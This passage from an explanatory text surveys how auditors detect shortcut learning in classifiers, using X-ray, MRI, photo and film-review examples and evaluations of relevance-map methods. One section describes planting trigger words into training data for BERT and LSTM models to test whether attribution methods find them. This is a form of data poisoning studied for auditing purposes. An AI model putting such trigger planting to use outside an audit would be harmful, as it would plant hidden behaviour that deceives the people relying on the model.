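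That difference is the smallest possible share of pictures that switch with the tag but not with the patch. The count is 312 pictures, or 78%, if all 40 that switched with the patch are among the 352 that switched with the tag, and 352 if none are. An auditor who records both results for every picture can report the exact share.

Adebayo and colleagues trained models on data with planted shortcuts, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of these shortcuts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. They used these limits to get clear cases to compare, but the limits are not pass marks for a real model. A model that scores 0.4 with the tag and 0.05 with the patch is well below the 0.85 limit, but it still depends on the tag in at least a third of the pictures.

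The score differs from the error rate in use, which also depends on how many pictures carry a tag. If only 1% of the non-horse pictures in use carry one, a score of 0.88 would mean that about 0.9% of them are misclassified as horses. The score also leaves out changes too small to switch the predicted class, so the auditor should report the average change in the class score as well.

### The cut-and-paste horse test

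Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the effect of the source tag by removing it from some pictures and adding it to another. When they cut it out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction became significantly weaker. The prediction of the neural network, whose relevance maps had highlighted the horse and rider, stayed virtually the same. They then pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari that the Fisher vector classifier had correctly classified as a car, and its prediction changed to "horse".

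The neural network serves as a control in this experiment. Its answers stayed the same after the cut, so the edited pictures must still have shown a recognisable horse. The Fisher vector classifier could still be more sensitive than the network to any cut. An auditor can check this by cutting an equally large piece from another corner.

Cutting the tag out of a horse picture tests whether the model needs the tag to predict "horse", and pasting it into a picture without a horse tests whether the tag alone is enough. An auditor who runs only one of these tests can miss a real dependence on the tag. If the model predicts "horse" whenever it detects either a horse or a tag, cutting won't change its prediction, but pasting the tag into the Ferrari picture will cause a misclassification. If the model requires both, only cutting will change its prediction.

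### Errors that editing an input can introduce

Removing a feature leaves a gap that the auditor has to fill. A black rectangle in the corner of a photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change because of the rectangle rather than the missing feature. The auditor can repeat the test with several fills, such as a blurred patch and a piece of the adjacent background, and trust only changes that occur with all of them. Removal can also miss a shortcut if a second cue carries the same information. If a clinic's photographs have both a tag and a distinctive border, a model that needs only one of them will give the same answer without the tag.

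An inserted feature can cover something the model legitimately relies on, or appear where it never occurs in the data. A model that responds to a tag only in the lower left corner will not respond to one in the middle of the picture, and the auditor may wrongly clear the model. The tag should therefore go where real tags appear, and the neutral patch should go in the same place.

Some cues, such as a patient's posture or the brightness of an image, have no outline and can't be cut out. For these, an auditor can use a generative network to produce a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered version of an input that gets a different prediction. But the network may change several features at once. In an invented example, an X-ray has log-odds of −8 for a disease. A generated version has cloudier lungs, which add 2, a different text marker, which adds 5, and a darker border, which adds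 4. The total rises to +3 and the prediction switches, although no single change would have been enough. A doctor who noticed only the lungs might conclude that the model works as intended. To separate the effects, the auditor can copy the changes into the original image one at a time and in combination.

In all these tests the model stays the same and only its inputs change. Researchers sometimes remove a feature from the whole dataset and train a new model instead. This tests whether the remaining information is enough for a good score. It doesn't show what the original model used, because the new model may rely on features that the original one ignored.

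### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

An intervention test shows that a model's predictions depend on a feature, but not how much harm that dependence will do in deployment. Testing the model on data from another source can show the harm directly, although a drop in the score does not identify its cause. Both kinds of evidence are well documented for chest X-ray models.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested older types of image network using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. An image network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

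Much of the internal score reflects a difference between the two training hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from the NIH. Images can be ranked by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. This ranking places a random pneumonia X-ray above a random other X-ray in about 73% of pairs and ties them in another 25%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on their test images.

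The rule is useless within a single hospital, and the joint network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than these, and is higher than the AUCs achieved there by networks trained only at the NIH (0.725) or only at Mount Sinai (0.756). Combining the hospitals did not visibly harm the network's performance in Indiana, but it made the internal score far too optimistic.

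A network can exploit the difference only if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Removing the token would therefore leave plenty of other evidence, and an auditor who tried only that could wrongly conclude that the hospital didn't matter.

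The ability to recognise a hospital does not prove that the pneumonia network did so, so Zech and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
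|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the internal and outside scores were almost equal. The internal score rose as the rates moved apart, whichever hospital had more cases. This is strong evidence that the link between hospital and disease inflated the internal score. The evidence that the link lowered the Indiana score is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% interval for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819).

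The problem can also arise within a single hospital. Another network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or the wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two locations used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

Zech and colleagues could not fully explain the differences between hospitals. Mount Sinai had many patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled its reports also counted cases as pneumonia when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospitals therefore differed in what a "pneumonia" label meant as well as in how they took X-rays.

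### COVID-19 detectors and their altered X-rays

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Every systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly, a problem known as worst-case confounding. Researcher Joseph Janizek explains in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that a system can therefore learn to recognise the datasets without learning anything about the disease.

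In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; peer-reviewed version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach to audit it. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their second seemed safer because its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. Networks trained on either dataset reached AUCs above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Since random guessing gives 0.5, a fall from 0.992 to 0.76 removes about half of a network's advantage over guessing.

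The researchers checked other explanations for the performance gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not cause it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because many of the published X-rays probably showed obvious signs of disease, while the Spanish X-rays had been labelled positive from a laboratory test alone.

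Relevance maps then suggested specific shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues computed them with expected gradients, using the negative training X-rays as references. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left/right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the heart's outline. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to assess COVID-19.

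The researchers used CycleGAN to generate counterfactual X-rays and look for differences that the maps might miss. One network, G, converts negative X-rays into ones that look positive, and another, F, does the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish converted X-rays from real ones, and training adjusts G and F until the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Training also penalises the difference between an X-ray x and F(G(x)), the result of converting x and then converting it back, so that the converted image still resembles the original.

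The converted X-rays had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a doctor would expect, but they also had different markers and borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new class. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the conversion altered most of the features their classifiers used. But G and F learn how the two sets of images differ, including in ways a classifier may not use. The change in class therefore does not show how much the lungs, markers and borders each contributed.

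The researchers examined the markers separately by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edited X-ray | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative, with the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |

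The last column is calculated from the published p-values, which are (r + 1)/(n + 1) when r of n random patches had a larger effect. The marker raised the model's probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray from about one in a million to just under 50%, so the predicted class stays the same with a threshold of 50%. This X-ray would count as unaffected in a spurious score, so the change in the model's output is worth reporting too.

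In a similar test, moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised its log-odds by about 6.5. Again, only 4 of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. Shoulder position differed between the sources because staff had positioned the patients differently.

Random patches are a fairly weak control because most of them contain only tissue or background. Unrelated white text would be a stricter test of whether the model reacted to this particular marker or to any sharp, bright object.

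DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model relying on a shortcut can still perform well on outside data. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, and the networks could still do both on X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both the training and outside data, using sex as evidence will improve a model's performance on both. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but their experiments do not measure this share, because they show that a network can detect sex and beam direction but not how much the COVID-19 classifiers relied on either.

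### High scores on a public benchmark

Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, tested three published COVID-19 models on data from outside COVIDx, the collection used to develop them. COVIDx combines several public sources, and the models classify its X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia. After training on COVIDx, all three had AUCs above 0.93 for every class on its test images. The outside data were one set drawn from two other public collections and another from a hospital trust in Leeds.

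| Model | Accuracy on COVIDx | Accuracy on outside set | Accuracy in Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |
| Always answering "COVID-19" | – | 35% | 45% |

The last row, calculated from the number of images in each class, shows that none of the models was clearly better in Leeds than a program that always gives the same answer. ITN Online, a medical imaging news site, reported evidence that several hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave told the site that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

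Harkness and colleagues found possible shortcuts in COVIDx. Almost all the children's X-rays were among the non-COVID images, so a model could use signs of age to tell the two classes apart. Images from one COVID-19 source consistently contained disc-shaped markers. The images also came in different sizes, and resizing them can leave traces that identify the source.

They also found problems unrelated to shortcuts. Of 4,305 "pneumonia" images from one source, only 264 were originally labeled as pneumonia. The others showed various lung conditions. The "normal" class contained only healthy-looking lungs, whereas the no-pneumonia class in the outside set included other diseases. Because the outside task was harder and the models had been trained on wrong labels, even a model with no shortcuts would probably have lost accuracy.

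A clinical review of 500 relevance maps supports the suspicion that shortcuts were part of the problem. The maps were made with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions that mattered in one of a network's last layers. Even when the prediction was correct, they tended to highlight bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas typical of COVID-19. Harkness and colleagues describe this as a trend and don't give a count. They did not alter the highlighted areas to see whether the predictions changed. Adding disc-shaped markers to negative X-rays, for example, would have tested one of the suspected shortcuts directly.

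Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, removed everything outside the lungs from X-rays and trained new networks on what was left. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. The best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full X-rays to 0.83 on the lungs alone. Some Grad-CAM maps of the full X-rays highlighted text printed on the image, which is one possible reason for the drop. The researchers suspect the label "AP Portable", which appears on X-rays of patients too ill to stand.

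The lower score may be more realistic, but removing the background didn't remove every trace of the source. When Teixeira and colleagues trained networks to recognise which collection an image came from, the best average F1 score for the two main collections was 0.93 with full X-rays and 0.78 with the lungs alone. A relevance map that stays inside the lungs therefore doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is sound. The model may be using the contrast or sharpness of lung tissue in images from a particular source.

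### Finding the cause of a fall

A model's score can fall on new data even when both datasets come from the same institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another, collected over a longer period. To explore why, the researchers retrained the model on the new set, fine-tuned it, constrained its parameters, and redrew the original training set 200 times. The redrawn sets help to show how much of a difference could be due to which patients happened to be chosen for training.

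Testing on several outside datasets gives the auditor more results to compare. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) created four datasets to test five networks, including COVID-Net, within and across datasets. If a model fails only where a certain marker is missing, it is more likely to rely on that marker, although other differences between the datasets could also explain the failure.

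An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can neutralise it in the original test images to estimate how much it contributes to the model's loss of accuracy on outside data. Suppose a model's accuracy is 95% on internal X-rays and 70% at a new hospital. The auditor covers the left/right marker in every internal X-ray, and accuracy falls to 74%. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere lowers accuracy only to 94%. The marker then accounts for about 20 of the 25 points lost, provided that the new hospital's markers give the model no useful information. If accuracy had stayed near 94% in both tests, either the loss would have another cause or the model would have a second cue for the same information.

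The two kinds of evidence can also disagree.

| Effect of altering the feature | Score on outside data | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions change | Falls | The feature may have caused the fall | Neutralise it in the internal test images |
| Predictions change | Holds up | The shortcut may also work at the outside site | Find a site where the feature is absent or reversed |
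| Predictions stay the same | Falls | Another shortcut, different labels, harder cases or an input shift | Compare labels and case mix, then search again |
| Predictions stay the same | Holds up | The suspicion may have been wrong | Check that the edit removed every trace of the feature |

A model with a confirmed shortcut can still score well on outside data, which makes it easy to mistake for a safe one. If the outside pictures come from a second agency that also watermarks class B, an intervention test would still expose the watermark rule, because adding a watermark to a picture of class A would change the model's answer to B.

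### Brain outlines and Alzheimer's disease

Even when an experiment identifies the information that gives a model its accuracy, researchers can disagree about whether the model should use it. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied skull-stripping, a common preparation step in which software deletes everything outside the brain from a scan. They used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it, matched for age and sex. They kept all scans from one person in the same part of the data, so the network couldn't score well by recognising individuals.

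The researchers prepared eight versions of the scans, half with the skull and half without, and trained the same small network on each. In six of the eight, a brightness threshold turned every point black or white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. The accuracies below are averages over up to 30 training runs per version, with different splits and starting parameters.

| Brightness values | With skull | Without skull |
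|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull from the images raised accuracy by ten points. With the skull removed, eliminating the contrast inside the brain made little difference to accuracy, so the brain's shape and volume are enough for a good score. Relevance maps from layer-wise relevance propagation were also brightest along the brain's outline. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that removing the skull leads networks to rely on an outline that the software introduced, which they call a Clever Hans effect.

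Each version had its own newly trained networks, so the table does not prove that the network trained on the original brightness values ignored them. The researchers therefore compared the relevance maps. The maps for the original scans without a skull had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with those for the three black-and-white versions, but only 0.08 to 0.23 with those for scans that kept the skull. This supports the claim that networks trained on scans without a skull use similar information, but the similarity is moderate. For the most relevant 10% of each map, the overlap was at most 17% of the combined area.

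Whether the outline is a shortcut is also debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a sign of it. Removing the skull may make real shrinkage easier for a small network to detect. The results from the high-threshold scans with the skull support this reading. Their brightness values were as simple as those of the other black-and-white scans, and the software had not cut out the brain, yet accuracy was 78.0%. According to Tinauer and colleagues, networks trained at this threshold also used the hippocampus, where shrinkage is an established marker of the disease.

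The software could still introduce a real shortcut if it made different errors on the brains of patients and healthy people, for example by cutting too deeply where the brain has shrunk. Tinauer and colleagues recommend routinely testing how sensitive models are to changes in how scans are prepared. For example, one could remove the skull from the same scans with two programs and give both versions to one trained network. Both versions show the same brain, so any difference between the predictions would have to come from the software.

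## Missed flaws and false alarms in explanations

An auditor can test a suspected shortcut by altering the highlighted marker and measuring the effect, but this does not show how many shortcuts the relevance maps missed. To count those, researchers need models with known flaws. They plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm by experiment that the model relies on it, and then check whether the explanations point to it. They also apply the same explanation method to a second model without the flaw to see how readily it produces false alarms.

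### A planted background that attributions highlighted

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The researchers computed relevance maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a mask that puts all relevance on the background and none on the animal. They measured the similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images region by region. SSIM is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

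A second mask weighted the background by each method's own map of the background without an animal, so each method was partly compared with itself. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 with this mask. VarGrad scored 0.98 with it but only 0.075 with the first mask, which is the stricter test. Most methods did reasonably well with the first mask.

Attributions were less useful for detecting another planted flaw, mislabelled training images. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, the attribution maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as those from a model trained with the correct label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99).

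The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw each model's predictions and maps and rated whether they would recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image) and 3 with integrated gradients. The model that relied on backgrounds received 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong.

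### Tags, stripes and blur

A background that fills most of the picture is easy to detect. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted three other shortcuts: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each shortcut appeared in only one class, such as the pre-puberty stage for hands. They used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on a shortcut.

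The tests covered gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Four measures based on the structural similarity index (SSIM) describe different ways the resulting maps can succeed or fail.

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Shortcut model on images with the cue; a mask of the cue | The maps point to the cue |
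| Unknown cue | Shortcut model and sound model, both on images without the cue | The shortcut model's maps look normal |
| False alarm | Sound model and shortcut model, both on images with the cue | The maps do not distinguish the models |
| False alarm against mask | Sound model on images with the cue; a mask of the cue | The maps point to a cue the model ignores |

The results for the tag were as follows, averaged over five models per condition.

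| Task and method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | False alarm against mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Bone age, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knee, gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knee, SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
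| Knee, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knee, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues read an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On this scale, the shortcut models' maps mostly had moderate or high similarity to the tag. An auditor who suspects a visible tag can therefore expect to see it in the maps if the images contain it and the maps explain the class it accompanies. The results for stripes were similar.

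The last column shows that maps of sound models also resembled the tag, with values from 0.41 to 0.81, so a highlighted tag is not proof that a model relies on the shortcut. An auditor needs the similarity to differ between the two kinds of model. For integrated gradients on hands, it was 0.67 for shortcut models and 0.46 for sound ones. On dogs, it was 0.79 and 0.77, and with plain gradients the sound models' maps resembled the tag more (0.76) than the shortcut models' maps did (0.71). An auditor could hardly tell from such a dog map which kind of model had produced it.

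These values are similarities, so they don't measure what percentage of maps would have misled someone. Some of the attribution on the tag may also be correct, because a tag can still slightly affect a model with a low spurious score.

For blur, the maps failed even though the researchers knew what to look for. The table gives the known-cue measure.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
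|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knee | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

One possible reason is that blurring removes edges and texture, which leaves little for a relevance map to outline. An auditor who saw faint, scattered relevance on a blurred background would probably take it for noise.

Concept vectors had similar limits. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and produced fewer false alarms than attributions, but they detected blur poorly. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate a problem. Automatic concept discovery isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

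### What maps of clean images can reveal

An auditor who has never thought of tags may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions would not reveal the flaw in this case, because a shortcut model whose maps look like a sound model's gives the auditor no cause for concern. They cite the unknown-cue measure as evidence.

The numbers support this argument only for guided backpropagation, where similarity was 0.64 to 0.75. For the other three methods, similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag and 0.22 to 0.38 for blur, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. On clean images, the maps of shortcut models and sound models differed considerably.

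The conclusion may still be right, because an auditor usually has only one model and no sound one to compare it with. A map can look normal even if it differs greatly from the map a sound model would produce. Even with a second model, the auditor would need to know how much sound models normally differ. Apicella and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy can rank features differently. If two sound models trained with different seeds also had a similarity of about 0.35, a value that low would not indicate a shortcut. If their similarity were 0.8, an auditor who can train a reference model might detect the flaw from clean images alone.

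The unknown-cue measure therefore can't settle whether a person would notice something wrong. That takes an experiment with people.

### How 200 people rated the models

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed models for deployment, again on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen subset of participants about possible shortcuts. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, concept scores or a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control condition showed only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

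| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective for people without a warning, since none led them to reject the shortcut model. That is fair, because their median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But every type of explanation lowered that median from 4, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept scores, the sound model kept its median of 4, so the additional doubt was about the right model. The ranking of training images lowered both models' medians to 3, which looks more like general doubt.

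An organisation that investigates doubtful models might respond to this much doubt with an intervention test, but one that can only approve or reject a model would probably still deploy it.

Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. The paper marks the SmoothGrad result for the sound model as significant too, although its median equals the control median. Among people warned that shortcuts exist, only concept scores brought the shortcut model's median down to 2. People who got the warning but saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a higher median than the sound one, so the warning alone did not help them.

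### Randomisation checks

A simpler test needs no planted shortcut. If a relevance map depends on what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

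Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, randomizing the top layers changed the signs of the attributions so much that their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. Yet the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a reference, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradient is noise. This could explain some of the false alarms for tags, because printed letters have a sharp outline whether or not the model uses them.

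*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result of the weight check depends on the data. If a picture has a single object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both show that object because the picture contains little else. Its experiments used images with several objects, where only one determined the label. On these images, ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and the maps for a random network looked clearly different.

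The experiments with planted tags give some support to this reply. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-cue value in all three tasks. On knees and dogs it also had the largest gap between shortcut models and sound ones (0.13 and 0.07). Plain gradients pass the 2018 checks, but they missed the blur, and they highlighted tags that the model did not use. Auditors can use the randomisation checks to find methods that need a closer look, but passing them is not evidence that a method will find a particular shortcut.

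### Planted words

Explanation methods can contradict each other even on a short sentence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the word "eastwood" got the highest score from one gradient method, the lowest from gradient × input and LIME, and an intermediate one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected the model relied on actors' names would not know which result to believe.

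To find out which methods to trust, they developed a protocol with six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Insert it into copies of real texts, give these copies the label that the shortcut dictates, and add them to the training data. Prepare a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
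4. Check that the first model is almost always right on the special test set and that the second is at chance.
5. Rank the words of each test text with every attribution method.
6. Count how often the planted words are at the top.

The fourth step tests whether the models learned the planted shortcut, without using any explanation. Models trained on the mixed data were right on at least 99.7% of the special test texts, while those trained on the original data got 50%. On ordinary test texts, the shortcut lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so it would barely have affected an ordinary validation score.

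The researchers used two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. They planted single words, pairs of words that determine the label only in combination, and pairs whose order determines the label. Precision is the share of the top one or two ranked words that were planted. The table gives ranges across the three collections for an LSTM (an older network that processes text word by word) and for BERT, a transformer, with settings that worked comparatively well.

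| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

No method was best for both models. In the LSTM, gradient × input found all the single words, but its precision for one type of word pair in long reviews was 0.35. A precision near 0.5 for pairs often means that the method finds one word of the pair and misses the other, which could lead an auditor to test the wrong hypothesis.

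Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A word's gradient is a vector with one number for each dimension of the word's embedding, and the auditor has to reduce it to a single score. For BERT, using the vector's length (its L2 norm) gave a precision of 0.87 to 1.00, while using the mean of its numbers gave 0.34 to 0.46. For integrated gradients, raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 changed little, but changing the reference from BERT's padding token to its mask token raised precision from 0.14 to 0.71 for ordered pairs in short reviews.

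These figures come from one training run per model and measure only missed flaws. The protocol's second model confirms that the shortcut is necessary for the task. Applying the attribution methods to that model too would show how often they give high ranks to words that the model has not learned to use.

### Tracing a shortcut to the training images

A map of a test image cannot highlight a cue that isn't in the image, even if the missing cue caused the error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that separates sheep from cows. Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep but left the test images unchanged. The network often classified the test sheep as cows. For one such sheep, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the animal, which did not reveal the cause of the error.

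Their method looks for the cause in the training data. It first computes how similarly a training image z and a test image z′ would change the model's parameters θ:

S(z, z′) = cos(∇_θ L(z), ∇_θ L(z′)),

where L is the loss. If S is close to 1, a training step that reduces the loss on z should also reduce it on z′. If S is negative, the step should increase the loss on z′. The method then takes the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image. The resulting map shows which part of the training image is responsible for the similarity. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with a red square, and the map highlighted the square.

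If every training image of a sheep had the square, finding squares among the influential sheep is unsurprising. The map adds new information by pointing to the square instead of the animal, whereas the ranking in the 2022 study identifies influential images but not the influential parts of them. In that study, Adebayo and colleagues warn that one common quality measure, the share of influential images from the test image's own class, improved when a model relied on a shortcut.

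Bacha and George also varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in a task with dogs, ships and cars. As the share grew, the network made more mistakes on ships with the patch, and more of the strongest pixels in the training maps fell inside it. They chose test images that contained the patch, so they already knew what to look for. They also did not directly test for false alarms. One could do this by putting the patch on half of the pictures in every class, so that it is common but useless for telling the classes apart, and checking whether the maps highlight it.

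### Relevance maps as error flags at a new hospital

Some hospitals may want to show a relevance map beside each prediction to help doctors spot wrong predictions. The map must then identify individual errors, which is a different task from finding a flaw in the model. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this use without planting any flaws. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH chest X-rays, then evaluated them on new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The reference labels came from radiologists' consensus for Stanford and Hanoi, and from written reports for the NIH.

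The researchers summarised each map by its enrichment,

E = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

If 80% of the attribution falls in a region that covers half of the image, E is 1.6. They then used the AUC to test how well E separates correct positive findings from false ones, compared with the model's confidence. They measured confidence as the distance of the model's output from the decision threshold. The convolutional network's results with Grad-CAM were as follows.

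| Site | AUC of enrichment | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

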